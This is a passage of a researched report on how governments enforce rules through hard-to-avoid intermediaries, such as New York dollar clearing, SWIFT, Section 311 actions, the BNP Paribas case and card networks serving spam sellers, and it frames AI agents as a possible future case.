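# Enforcing rules through intermediaries that mobile actors cannot avoid: from dollar clearing to AI agents

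## What a chokepoint is and how a dollar payment crosses one

When governments cannot reach the people they want to enforce rules against, they sometimes put pressure on a firm those people depend on, such as a bank, a card network, a chip maker or a company that rents out computing power. The government orders the firm to refuse service or report what its customers do, and punishes it if it fails to comply. The United States has used this method heavily since 2001, at first to find and block terrorist money, and later to pursue tax evaders, isolate Iran and keep advanced chips out of China. AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions over many steps with little human direction, can in principle move between companies' machines and between countries, so a newer question is whether the method could restrain them too.

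In this report, a mobile actor is a person, firm or program that can move its activity to another place or provider to escape a rule. An intermediary is a firm that supplies a service the actor needs. Pressure on an intermediary achieves little if the actor can easily replace it. A chokepoint is an intermediary, or a small group of them, that the actor cannot practically replace and that an enforcer can command.

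### Where a state's power stops

A state can write rules for conduct almost anywhere in the world, but it can arrest, seize and fine only where it has power. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert 2021) sets out the usual legal terms for this distinction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law through courts, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance with it.

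The classic statement of the difference between applying a law to events abroad and enforcing it there is the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1927 ruling in the Lotus case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus sailed on to Constantinople, where Turkish police arrested its officer of the watch, a Frenchman named Demons, and a Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine. France protested that Turkey had no right to try him. The Permanent Court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it, but that it has wide freedom to apply its own law in its own courts to events abroad. The judges found no rule that barred the Turkish prosecution.

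Turkey could punish Demons because his ship, the Lotus, had brought him to a Turkish port. If the Lotus had turned back for France, a Turkish court could have convicted him in his absence, but Turkey could not have punished him unless it persuaded France to hand him over.

A mobile actor stays out of the enforcer's reach. A sanctioned trader keeps no property in the enforcing state, a tax evader books his income through a company abroad, and an online seller registers a new firm the week after a court closes the old one. The enforcer can ask other governments for help, but they may be slow, unwilling or hostile. The firms that serve these actors usually find it harder to move. A bank has a licence, staff, buildings, thousands of other customers and deposits in several countries, and it would lose most of its value if it tried to start again under another name. So the enforcer looks for a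 supplier that cannot escape its jurisdiction, either because the supplier operates there or because it needs something there.

### A dollar payment between Mumbai and Istanbul

For much of world trade, the chokepoint is a bank account in New York. For example, an Indian importer might owe a Turkish supplier $500,000 for machine parts under a contract priced in dollars. The firms bank in Mumbai and Istanbul, neither has an office in the United States, and the parts never pass through the country.

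Neither bank can create dollars or hold an account for every other bank in the world, so each keeps a correspondent account, which is an account at another bank used to make payments in that bank's country and currency. *Dollar and the United States Exorbitant Power to Sanction*, an article on the legal side of the dollar's role, calls it "a bank account for a bank". Schenk (2021) traces such relationships between banks in different countries back to the eighteenth century. With these accounts, the payment runs as follows.

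1. The importer tells its bank in Mumbai to pay $500,000 to the supplier's account in Istanbul. The bank takes the money from the importer, in dollars or in rupees at the day's rate.
2. The Mumbai bank sends a message to New York Bank A, where it holds its dollar account, asking Bank A to pay the Istanbul bank for the benefit of the supplier.
3. Bank A checks the names in the message against US sanctions lists. If it finds no match, it subtracts $500,000 from the Mumbai bank's account.
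4. Bank A pays New York Bank B, where the Istanbul bank holds its dollar account. It does so over one of two American systems, CHIPS or Fedwire.
5. Bank B runs its own check and adds $500,000 to the Istanbul bank's account.
6. The Istanbul bank adds $500,000, less any fees, to the supplier's account.

The dollars began as a balance at one New York bank and ended as a balance at another, without ever going to Turkey. The two foreign banks recorded the payment in their own customers' accounts. If one New York bank holds both correspondent accounts, it skips the fourth step and changes two entries in its own books.

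Dollar clearing is the settling of dollar payments between banks. Fedwire is a public system operated by the Federal Reserve Banks, according to *Interbank Payment and Messaging Systems*, a handbook for US bank examiners. It moves each payment separately and in full between banks' accounts at the Federal Reserve. CHIPS, a private system, saves its members money by setting payments against each other. If Bank A owes Bank B $500 million in one morning and Bank B owes Bank A $480 million, the two need only $20 million between them to settle. The *CHIPS®* page of The Clearing House, the company that runs the system, reports that CHIPS settled an average of about $26 for each dollar of funding in 2025. It also reports daily traffic of more than $2 trillion in more than 630,000 payments, or roughly $3 million a payment. CHIPS settles payments continuously through the day, and The Clearing House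 treats each payment as final and irrevocable once CHIPS has released and settled it.

Only 43 banks take part in CHIPS directly. All other banks, including the ones in Mumbai and Istanbul, reach it through a correspondent. The saving from matching opposing payments also gives banks a reason to stay with CHIPS, because a smaller rival would have fewer payments to match and would need more funding for each dollar it settled.

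Some dollar payments avoid New York. If the Indian and Turkish firms both keep dollar accounts at the same bank in Istanbul, that bank can move the money between them without telling anybody in the United States. When the firms use different banks, New York is hard to avoid. The law scholars Abely and Anderson (2026), citing Martin Vogt, write that settling a dollar wire transfer necessarily involves a US financial institution.

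The US government can therefore act through two groups of banks. Banks A and B are in the United States and must obey American orders to freeze or reject a payment. The foreign banks are outside the country, but each keeps money in a New York account that it needs in order to serve its clients. The government can fine them for payments that broke American rules, as it did on a large scale after 2001, or tell American banks to close their accounts. David Cohen, a former Treasury under-secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, called the loss of American access "a significant if not mortal wound" for a foreign bank or business.

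Lawyers disagree about whether international law lets the United States base sanctions on dollar clearing. The modern American summary of the rules requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it regulates. Ryngaert doubts that every territorial link is strong enough, and he singles out the use of US correspondent accounts to clear dollars as an open case. A post on the Transnational Litigation Blog, *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026), goes further and argues that sanctions resting solely on clearing through New York breach customary international law. Scholars also disagree about whether to class such cases as primary sanctions, which bind people and dealings under the sanctioning state's jurisdiction, or, as Abely and Anderson note, as secondary sanctions, which penalise foreigners for dealings that need have no link to that state.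 A bank that may lose its New York account seldom waits for these questions to be settled, because the United States can enforce its rules where the account is held, however weak its legal claim to make them may be.

### SWIFT carries the message

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries messages between banks. It does not move money, though newspapers often say it does. In the payment from Mumbai, it appears only in the second step and in the later messages between banks. It delivers the instruction, verifies the sender's identity and keeps a record. The money moves when the New York banks change their ledgers.

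*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), the article that supplied most of this subject's vocabulary, recounts the origins of the SWIFT network. Until the 1970s, banks sent payment instructions by public telegram and telex, which were slow and insecure. First National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, built a private system that it hoped to sell to other banks. Other American banks and several European ones feared depending on a competitor, so they founded SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. SWIFT carried its first message in 1977. By 2016 it carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year for some 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries.

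A government can cut a bank off from payment messaging or from the dollars themselves, and the effects differ. A bank expelled from SWIFT still owns its dollar balance and could send instructions some other way, at greater cost and risk of error. If a bank loses its correspondent account, it can still send instructions, but they have no balance to draw on. The two measures also require action by different governments, since SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative and the dollar accounts are in New York.

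### Why networks concentrate, and who can use the hub

Farrell and Newman argue that global networks become more concentrated around a few hubs over time. They describe a network as a set of nodes, such as banks, joined by ties, such as the accounts between them, and they give several reasons why a few nodes end up with most of the ties. New members prefer to connect to a node that already has many connections. A service such as payment messaging becomes more useful to each user as more users join. Central nodes handle more business and learn faster, which attracts still more partners. Once a few nodes dominate, anyone who wants to leave has to persuade many others to leave at the same time. Farrell and Newman were responding to a common view of globalisation, in which states and firms depend on one another in so many ways that nobody gains a lasting hold over anyone else. Robert Keohane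 and Joseph Nye, who gave that view its best-known form, conceded that the United States looked like the hub of many networks, but they expected other hubs to appear and the imbalance to shrink.

The dollar fits the account well. Research summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago ranks correspondent banks by PageRank, a score that rises when well-connected banks connect to a bank. The dollar's central correspondents held a much larger share than those of the euro (51%) and the yuan (52%). Oil fits badly because, as Farrell and Newman themselves point out, it has so many sellers and buyers that no single point controls the trade.

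A state that controls a hub gains two kinds of power. One is the panopticon effect, the power to see what passes through the hub, named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer can watch everybody. In 1992 the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, asked SWIFT for access to its records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the records. SWIFT kept a copy of its data in Virginia, within reach of American law, and it complied. The Treasury secretly used the records for years to trace terrorist money.

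The chokepoint effect is the power to deny access. In February 2012 a US Senate committee adopted language that would have let the government sanction SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. In March the European Union banned SWIFT's service to the Iranian institutions on its sanctions list, and SWIFT disconnected them. Iran then made regaining access one of its main demands in the nuclear negotiations.

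Farrell and Newman name two conditions for using either power. The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub, and it must have domestic laws and agencies able to use it. The European Union had jurisdiction over SWIFT but largely failed the second condition, since it had nothing like the Treasury's sanctions office and could act only when its members agreed. The United States met both conditions in finance. On the internet, it had the hubs and surveillance laws it needed to watch others, but it had promised to largely leave online business alone and lacked the legal means to make American technology firms shut others out.

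This last example doesn't fit the theory neatly. *The New Network Literature* (Stuster, 2021), a review of a later book on these ideas, describes Natasha Tusikov's chapter on WikiLeaks. Under American pressure, payment firms stopped handling the site's donations, it lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. The pressure was informal, with no law requiring the firms to act. Farrell and Newman also expected the United States to need European agreement to cut off a bank from SWIFT, yet in 2018 SWIFT dropped Iranian banks under the threat of American sanctions while the European Union objected. A firm with enough at stake in another country may obey that country over its own.

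Stuster also relays a criticism from another contributor, Bruce Jentleson, that the theory measures power without enough attention to whether the target does what the enforcer wants. An enforcer may be able to close a hub without getting the result it wants, and simple arithmetic shows how large that gap can be.

### What the intermediary and the target each decide

Start with the bank. Let *m* be its yearly profit from a client, *p* the chance in a given year that the enforcer catches and punishes it for serving that client, and *L* what the punishment would cost. A bank that cares only about money drops the client when

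*p* × *L* > *m*.

Suppose a trader who sells to a sanctioned buyer brings the bank $200,000 a year. If the bank has a 2% chance of a $50 million punishment, the expected penalty is $1 million, five times the profit, so the bank would do better to drop the trader. If the punishment were instead losing its New York account, at a loss of $2 billion, a chance of one in ten thousand would be enough to cancel the profit. This is why the threat works even on banks that have never paid a fine. The profit is also usually thin. Financier Worldwide's *Will enforcement of US sanctions reshape how US-dollar transactions are cleared?* describes dollar clearing as a low-margin commodity business that depends on volume.

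The trader, by contrast, compares what the activity is worth to him with the cost of the cheapest route still open, and gives up only when the route costs more. Say he ships $30 million of goods a year and makes a profit of $3 million before the cost of getting paid. His choices might look like this, using invented but plausible figures.

| Route | Yearly cost | Left for the trader |
|---|---|---|
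| Original bank, in dollars | $0.1 million | $2.9 million |
| Exchange house in a third country, 4% of turnover | $1.2 million | $1.8 million |
| Payment in goods through a middleman, 7% | $2.1 million | $0.9 million |
| Cash by courier, 12% | $3.6 million | a loss of $0.6 million |

When the enforcer threatens the bank, it complies fully and drops the trader at once. The trader moves to the exchange house, pays $1.1 million more a year and keeps shipping. If the enforcer closed the exchange house too, the trader could still gain $0.9 million a year by paying in goods. He stops only when that route is closed as well. Pressure on the first bank therefore acted as a tax on him. A competitor who earned 3% on turnover would have stopped trading rather than pay the extra cost of the exchange house, so the same measure can reduce a trade without ending it.

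Whether enforcement works also depends on how quickly the enforcer can find the trader compared with how quickly he can move. Suppose he can always find another ordinary bank, and each move costs him $200,000 in paperwork, new companies and frozen balances. If the enforcer needs four months to find him each time, he moves three times a year and loses $600,000. To make him quit, the enforcer would have to find him about fifteen times a year, or every three to four weeks.

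Often the bank does not know which client the enforcer is after. Suppose that one client in a hundred in some line of business is a target, and that serving a target carries the same expected penalty of $1 million. That averages $10,000 a client. If the average client brings in $4,000 and a thorough check costs $6,000, the bank loses money whether it checks or not, so it drops all hundred, including the ninety-nine who have done nothing wrong. Bankers call this de-risking.

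These calculations simplify real life. No bank knows *p*, and a frightened compliance department will overestimate it. Some banks also refuse clients because they object to what those clients do. But the calculations still suggest four questions to ask about any supposed chokepoint.

1. Can the target replace the intermediary? What counts is the price of the cheapest remaining route, set against what the activity is worth. Dollar clearing scores high for a large company that sells in dollars worldwide and lower for a smuggler who will take gold or dirhams.
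2. Can the intermediary recognise the target? If the trader hides behind a new company, Bank A sees an unfamiliar name that matches nothing on its list. The enforcer then has trouble proving that the bank should have known, and *p* falls for the bank as well.
3. Can the enforcer credibly punish the intermediary? This takes jurisdiction, an agency able to act, and a penalty the enforcer is willing to carry out. Closing the accounts of a small provincial bank costs the United States almost nothing. Closing those of one of the world's largest would injure the American banks that deal with it every day, and everyone involved knows this.
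4. Who else is hurt? The list begins with the lawful clients a nervous bank drops. It can include the enforcer too, since states and firms that feel exposed have a reason to build another route. Harold James, another contributor to the volume Stuster reviewed, thinks that overuse is now what undoes a dominant power, though Stuster finds the evidence inconclusive and points out that a rising China would probably have built its own networks anyway.

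## How the United States reached foreign banks through New York, 2001 to 2015

Between 2001 and 2015 the US government learned to use foreign banks' New York accounts against people it could not reach directly. It ordered American banks to close some of these accounts, threatened to close others unless the foreign banks holding them dropped Iranian clients, and fined banks that had passed forbidden payments through New York.

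### Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act

President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act on 26 October 2001, six weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Section 311 of the act lets the Treasury find that a foreign country, foreign bank, type of account or class of transactions is of "primary money laundering concern". The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, makes these findings.

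FinCEN needs "reasonable grounds" for its conclusion, not proof of a crime, and it must first consult the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution* (2005) lists the factors it weighs, including how far criminals use a bank to launder money and how much lawful business the bank does. Some of the evidence may be classified, and if the bank sues, the government can show that evidence to the judge without the bank's lawyers present.

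A finding lets FinCEN choose among five "special measures" but does not itself require American banks to do anything. Four make American banks keep records or report information, for example on who really owns an account. The fifth forbids American banks to hold correspondent accounts for the foreign bank, or sets conditions on those accounts. FinCEN can impose the fifth measure only by regulation, after publishing a proposal and taking comments. It must also consider whether other countries are acting, what the measure would cost American banks, and whether it would disrupt payments or lawful business.

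Closing a bank's accounts this way is legally milder than blacklisting it. When the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds a company to its blacklist, Americans must freeze the company's property and stop dealing with it. Section 311 does not freeze property. If FinCEN used the fifth measure against the Istanbul bank in the earlier example, New York Bank B would have to close that bank's account. The Istanbul bank would keep its money, its licence and its other customers, but it would have nowhere to receive the $500,000. American banks would also have to watch for the Istanbul bank using another foreign bank's New York account, an arrangement known as a nested account.

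### Banco Delta Asia

Section 311 became famous through a small bank in Macau, a Chinese territory with its own financial regulator. Banco Delta Asia had eight branches, about 340 employees and about $35 million in equity, and only three commercial banks in Macau were smaller. On 15 September 2005 the Treasury named it a primary money laundering concern, and FinCEN proposed to ban its accounts at American banks. FinCEN alleged that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than twenty years, and that senior managers had accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars. Stuart Levey, the Treasury's under-secretary for terrorism and financial intelligence, called the bank a "willing pawn" of the North Korean government.

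Depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Stanley Au, the bank's main owner, said his group had moved enough funds from its Hong Kong subsidiaries to handle the run, according to Radio Free Asia's *Macau Calls For Calm in Wake of U.S. Money-Laundering Charge* (2005). South China Morning Post's *The man who forced Pyongyang back to the table* later put the withdrawals at more than $130 million in one trading day. That seems high for a bank that reported total assets of about $205 million the following July, and it may cover several days. The Macau government took over the bank's management and froze its North Korean accounts. Reuters put the frozen money at about $24 million, and other accounts range from $23 million to $25 million.

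Other banks reacted long before the American ban took effect. In HKMA's *Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act* (2005), a letter sent one day after the announcement, Hong Kong's banking regulator told the banks it supervised about the finding and advised them to consider "appropriate actions" if they had any relationship with Banco Delta Asia. Many correspondent banks in North America, Europe and Asia closed its accounts. By the time FinCEN imposed the ban in its *Amendment to the Bank Secrecy Act Regulations* (2007), Banco Delta Asia reported that it had no correspondent account left in the United States. The rule took effect on 18 April 2007, nineteen months after the finding.

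The Treasury had encouraged banks to go further than the law required. Its officials visited China, Hong Kong, Macau, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam to persuade bankers to cut ties with North Korea, and warned them that it was almost impossible to tell the country's lawful business from the rest. In 2006 Levey, citing news reports, said that at least two dozen foreign institutions had curtailed or suspended business with North Korea. He said in remarks carried by The Washington Times (2007) that financial institutions had gone "way beyond" what American law required. In April 2007 his colleagues Glaser and Szubin explained why to Congress in *Isolating Proliferators and Sponsors of Terror*. They said that most bankers did not want to help criminals, and that keeping a few suspect clients was not worth the risk to their business with the United States. The second reason is the comparison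 of a small profit with a large possible loss from the previous section.

American officials said openly that they had chosen Banco Delta Asia partly for its size. *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds* (McGlynn 2007), which is hostile to the policy, quotes David Asher, formerly the State Department's point man on North Korea, as saying that the bank "had never been the main offender in Macao" and was an easy target because its failure would not bring down the financial system. He said the real targets were several larger Chinese banks. Punishing a tiny bank carried little risk for the United States and still frightened the larger ones.

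The case against the bank remains disputed. In *Petition of Mr. Stanley Au and Delta Asia Group* (2007), Au, the bank's owner, said that North Korean business brought in about 7% of revenue and that the bank had more than 40,000 retail accounts in a territory of about 500,000 people. He also said that since 1994 it had sent its wholesale dollar notes to another bank to be checked for counterfeits. He complained that FinCEN had reviewed 300,000 pages of the bank's documents without citing one specific example of North Korean money laundering. Au had an interest in clearing his name. Glaser and Szubin had told Congress the month before that the investigation confirmed the concerns. They said the bank had concealed who was sending money, and that two business accounts secretly served North Korean banks and produced over 30% of its bulk cash turnover for several years. Outsiders cannot settle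 the dispute while some of the evidence is classified. The bank sued in 2013, and FinCEN withdrew its finding in August 2020 to settle the suit. Less than a year earlier, according to its *Withdrawal of the Notice of Finding Involving Banco Delta Asia SARL* (2020), FinCEN had judged the bank's controls still inadequate.

The pressure hurt North Korea, but it is less clear whether it changed the government's behavior. North Korea refused to discuss its weapons in the six-country disarmament talks until Washington dropped the action. It tested a nuclear device in October 2006, then agreed to a disarmament deal in February 2007. Brad Sherman, who chaired a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee, credited the Macau case with helping bring North Korea back to the talks, while McGlynn blamed it for stalling them. Both claims are plausible, because the frozen money gave Washington something to trade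 and gave North Korea a reason to refuse everything else until it got the money back.

Returning the money proved difficult because American officials could not quickly reassure the private banks they had so easily frightened. The United States agreed to its release in March 2007, but attempts to send it through Chinese, Russian and Italian banks failed. Wachovia, an American bank, would not handle it without the Treasury's approval. In June the Federal Reserve Bank of New York passed the money on to Russia, where a commercial bank credited it to the North Koreans. The total was more than $20 million from several dozen clients, according to the Macao SAR Government's *Banco Delta Asia remitted 20 million USD out of Macao*.

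The North Korean clients had started looking for other banks. FinCEN warned American banks to expect this in December 2005, and some of the clients appear to have moved to banks in China. *Shutdown* (Cowie, 2006), a speech by the British manager of a bank in Pyongyang, argued that criminals would go underground while legitimate businesses either gave up or had to use secretive methods that made them look suspicious. The manager's bank depended on such businesses, but the 2007 rule shows that even officials knew a bank could still reach dollars indirectly through nested accounts.

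### Iran, CISADA and the SWIFT disconnection

The Treasury was making the same argument to banks about Iran. By April 2007 its officials had met more than 40 banks worldwide, and Glaser and Szubin reported that many leading institutions had cut or ended their Iranian business. Some refused to issue new letters of credit, a bank's promise to pay an exporter once the shipping documents arrive. Others stopped handling dollars for Bank Saderat, a large Iranian state bank that the United States accused of sending money to Hizballah. Saderat switched to euros, so the United States could no longer reach those payments through dollar clearing and needed the help of European banks.

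Congress dealt with the euro route in 2010 through the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA), which President Barack Obama signed on 1 July. The act required the Treasury to bar or restrict the American correspondent accounts of foreign banks that knowingly did certain business with Iran. This business included significant transactions for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's parallel military force, or for Iranian banks that the United States had blacklisted over weapons or terrorism. The transactions could be in any currency and did not have to pass through the United States. A German bank that settled a large euro payment for a blacklisted Iranian bank could lose its New York account even though German law permitted the payment. Foreign banks therefore had to choose between these Iranian clients and access to the dollar.

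The Treasury rarely had to carry out the threat. In July 2012 it barred two banks, Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq and Bank of Kunlun in China. Elaf cut back its Iranian business, and the Treasury lifted the ban the next year. Kunlun, part of a Chinese state oil company's group, needed New York less than Elaf did. It had little American business to lose, so it kept handling payments between China and Iran.

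Another American law, signed on 31 December 2011, threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, including banks that paid it for oil. Countries that significantly cut their purchases of Iranian oil could win exemptions. From February 2013, exempt buyers also had to keep the money they owed Iran in accounts in their own country, and Iran could spend it mainly on that country's goods.

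In March 2012 the European Union added to the pressure by ordering SWIFT to disconnect listed Iranian banks. SWIFT disconnected about 30 on 17 March. Iranian banks that the European Union had not listed stayed connected, and listed banks could still try to send instructions by telex or through exchange houses in places such as Dubai. These routes were slower and more expensive, and foreign banks were already wary of handling the payments.

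Iran's trade fell sharply. The US Energy Information Administration estimated that the country exported about 2.5 million barrels of crude oil a day in 2011 and about 1.1 million in 2013. The rial lost more than half its value against the dollar in 2012. But other measures also affected Iran in the same months. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in July 2012 and barred European insurers, who covered most of the world's tankers, from insuring its cargoes. Asian buyers cut their purchases to keep their exemptions from American sanctions. Nobody can say with confidence how much of the fall each measure caused, because they overlapped and reinforced one another.

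The financial measures probably did more to stop Iran from using its oil money than from selling oil. In 2015 the US Treasury Secretary, Jack Lew, said that more than $100 billion of Iran's reserves abroad were under restrictions. Iran also found ways around the banks. Turkey exported about $6.5 billion of gold to Iran in 2012, mostly in return for natural gas, until a new American law closed that route in mid-2013.

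Smaller exporters had adapted earlier. Jamal Ibrahim Haidar studied Iranian customs records from January 2006 to June 2011 and found that exporters had redirected two-thirds of the non-oil exports hit by sanctions in 2008 to countries that had not imposed them. They had to cut their prices, so they kept trading at a cost, like the trader in the previous section who moved to an exchange house. Haidar's records end before the SWIFT disconnection and the central bank measures, so they don't show how well exporters coped with those.

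### BNP Paribas

American authorities also punished banks for payments already made. Lloyds agreed to pay $350 million in 2009, Credit Suisse $536 million later that year, and ING $619 million in 2012. Employees at these banks had removed or left out names that would have alerted the American banks handling the payments. The largest case was against BNP Paribas, France's biggest bank.

Prosecutors said that between 2004 and 2012 BNP Paribas knowingly moved more than $8.8 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned clients. Sudanese clients accounted for about $6.4 billion, Cuban clients for about $1.7 billion and clients linked to Iran for about $650 million. The Sudanese payments went mainly through the bank's Geneva subsidiary, which used a group of smaller banks it called satellite banks.

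1. A Sudanese bank that wanted to pay someone in dollars told BNP Paribas in Geneva to move the money from its account to the account of a satellite bank, also in Geneva. BNP Paribas made this transfer on its own books, so no American bank saw it.
2. The satellite bank then ordered a payment of the same amount to the final recipient. This payment cleared in New York.
3. The payment message named the satellite bank and left out the Sudanese one, so the New York bank's check against the sanctions list found nothing.

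Employees often left at least a day between the two transfers, which made them harder to connect. In 2005 a senior compliance officer warned colleagues that nine Arab banks had accounts whose only purpose was to clear dollars for Sudanese banks, but the business went on. Payments for an Iranian-controlled company continued into 2012, after the bank had begun an internal investigation.

BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in a New York state court on 30 June 2014 to falsifying business records and conspiracy. On 9 July it pleaded guilty in federal court to conspiring to break the two main American sanctions laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Trading with the Enemy Act. It agreed to forfeit $8.83 billion and pay a $140 million fine, a total of about $8.97 billion that the various authorities shared. In 2015 a federal judge confirmed the penalty and put the bank on probation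 for five years. The bank's net profit fell from €4.8 billion in 2013 to €157 million in 2014. Thirteen employees, including the chief operating officer, left the bank at the insistence of New York's financial regulator.

The regulator also suspended part of BNP Paribas's dollar clearing. Throughout 2015, the offices at the centre of the case, chiefly those financing oil and gas trade, could not clear dollars through the New York branch. For two years the bank could not clear dollars for unaffiliated banks through New York or London. The affected offices could still pay in dollars through another bank, and the rest of BNP Paribas cleared as before, whereas Banco Delta Asia had lost all direct access to dollar clearing. American officials had good reason to be gentler with BNP Paribas, which had about €1.8 trillion in assets and served large companies across Europe.

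French officials objected that much of this business was legal where it took place. Christian Noyer, the governor of the Bank of France, said the payments had broken no French, European or United Nations rule. President François Hollande wrote to Obama that the expected penalty was disproportionate. BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and never tested the objection in court. It would have struggled to argue that it had no tie to the United States, because many of the payments had gone through its own New York branch. A foreign firm with no American branch, staff or customers would have a stronger legal objection.

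### Does clearing in New York give the United States jurisdiction?

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Abely and Anderson, 2026) describes an Indian manufacturer that shipped tobacco to North Korea. Its customer paid in dollars through intermediaries outside the United States. The tobacco went nowhere near American territory, but the manufacturer agreed to pay $332,500 for breaking American sanctions because American banks had cleared the dollars. Currency-based jurisdiction is the claim that American law applies to a payment between foreigners when American banks clear the dollars.

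A New York bank may not provide a financial service to a sanctioned party. Since 2007, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act has also made it an offence for any person to cause someone else to break its rules. When a foreign company sends a forbidden payment in dollars, a New York bank unknowingly performs the banned service, and the United States charges the company with causing the breach. The company could have avoided this by using euros or rupees. The US argument is that it is regulating a service that its own banks provide on its own soil and that the foreign company chose to use.

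William Dodge, a law professor, accepts that the clearing happens in New York but denies that it gives the United States enough of a connection to the foreign sale. A state may make rules for conduct abroad that has effects at home, but those effects must be substantial. Dodge argues on the Transnational Litigation Blog that clearing a payment that starts and ends abroad does not disrupt the American financial system. It may weaken American sanctions, but he does not count this as an effect inside the United States because it happens overseas. Patrick Terry, another legal scholar whom Abely and Anderson cite, reaches a similar conclusion because he thinks clearing is not a substantial part of the deal.

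The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers only transactions by persons, or involving property, "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". American courts try to interpret statutes consistently with international law. Dodge therefore concludes that if clearing is too weak a link under international law, the act gives the president no power to punish foreigners on that basis alone. Congress could still grant that power, since American courts allow it to override international law if it says so clearly.

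Dodge's argument applies to fines and settlements against foreigners whose only link to the United States is that a bank there cleared their dollars. It would leave much of the American system intact. Section 311 and CISADA restrict which accounts American banks may keep in the United States, and a state has clear authority over banks on its own territory. Congress also expressly approved CISADA. Some critics separately object that the United States uses these accounts to control trade in which it has no legitimate interest.

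| American measure | Example | Link between the dealing and the United States | Usual legal class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on an American company | Amazon, for sales into Crimea, Iran and Syria | The seller is American | Primary sanction |
| Penalty for dollar clearing | Indian manufacturer's sale to North Korea | New York banks cleared the payment | Disputed, though the US government treats it as primary |
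| Loss of an American account under CISADA | Bank of Kunlun's services to Iranian banks | None needed | Secondary sanction |

Abely and Anderson leave open whether Dodge is right about the law and count what would be at stake if he were. They collected the 127 enforcement actions that OFAC made public between January 2017 and January 2025, which brought in about $3.16 billion in penalties and settlements. In 18 of them, the only American link was a correspondent account. Those 18 brought in about $1.2 billion, or 39% of the total. Eight more relied on such accounts alongside, or possibly alongside, other links. Together, the 26 cases made up 20% of the actions but 60% of the money.

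They also found that the practice may be changing. All fifteen actions that OFAC published in President Trump's second term up to 15 May 2026 relied on an American person or on conduct in the United States. Fifteen cases are too few to show a change of policy. If OFAC were still basing 14% of its cases on clearing alone, there would be about a one in ten chance that none of the fifteen did so. Banks still have little reason to relax, because a later administration could return to the old practice and punish payments made in the meantime.

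### The cost to lawful customers

De-risking can cut off banks as well as traders. A bank in a small country can lose its dollar correspondent because the correspondent doubts the bank's customers, or because checking them costs more than the account earns. The country's importers, charities and families who receive money from relatives abroad have to find another way to make or receive dollar payments.

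The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, has used SWIFT data to track the number of correspondent banking relationships. In 2020 its economists Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar reported that the number fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments rose. Latin America, the Caribbean and the small Pacific island states were among the hardest hit. In a 2015 World Bank survey, about half of the banking authorities that replied reported a decline. The Caribbean was the most affected region, and dollar accounts were affected more than accounts in other currencies.

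A country can lose correspondent relationships without losing service. Some banks merged, and others moved their payments to fewer correspondents to save money. The loss is serious when a country is down to one or two correspondents, because a single decision in New York or London can then cut it off. Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas and colleagues found that firms in emerging Europe exported less after their banks lost correspondents, and that the firms' total sales and employment also fell.

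Researchers have not been able to cleanly separate the effects of enforcement and low profits on the decline. Rice and her colleagues found that banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and weak controls on illicit money, as they would if they feared penalties. The World Bank's respondents cited both concern about financial crime rules and poor returns. Profits were also under pressure after the 2008 financial crisis because regulators made banks hold more capital. The two explanations overlap. If a correspondent earns $40,000 a year from a small Caribbean bank and must spend $60,000 checking its payments, it will report the account as unprofitable, even though the checks caused the loss. Banks' own explanations will therefore tend to understate the role of enforcement.

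## Cutting card payments to online sellers who kept moving, 2006 to 2012

While the US Treasury was pressing foreign banks over North Korea and Iran, Congress and several large companies put similar pressure on card payment firms to cut off online casinos and sellers of counterfeit drugs, software and watches. Many of these businesses operated from abroad, and the counterfeiters could replace a web address or a server within hours. This is the closest historical case to an AI agent that moves between machines, which would raise much the same problem.

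The counterfeiters found it much harder to replace the bank that collected their customers' card payments. The customer's card comes from one bank, the issuing bank, and the seller has a merchant account at another, the acquiring bank. When a customer types in a card number, the acquiring bank sends the issuing bank a request to approve the payment through a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The request includes a four-digit code for the seller's line of business, such as 5912 for a pharmacy. The money usually follows about a day later.

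### From a spam email to a bank in Baku

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the message to the bank that took the money. In one case, a network of hijacked computers sent an advertisement for Viagra on 27 October 2010. A Russian company had registered the site's web address nine days earlier. The computer that directed visitors to the site was in China, the shop ran on a machine in Brazil, and the payment page on one in Turkey. The money went to Azerigazbank in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days later a package arrived from Chennai, India.

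The team collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam. Automated browsers visited the sites, and software grouped pages that shared the same underlying code. The team found only 45 businesses behind 69,002 domains. Most were affiliate programmes, which supplied the shop, the payment service and the goods, and paid outsiders, in this case the spammers, a commission of 30 to 50% for bringing in customers.

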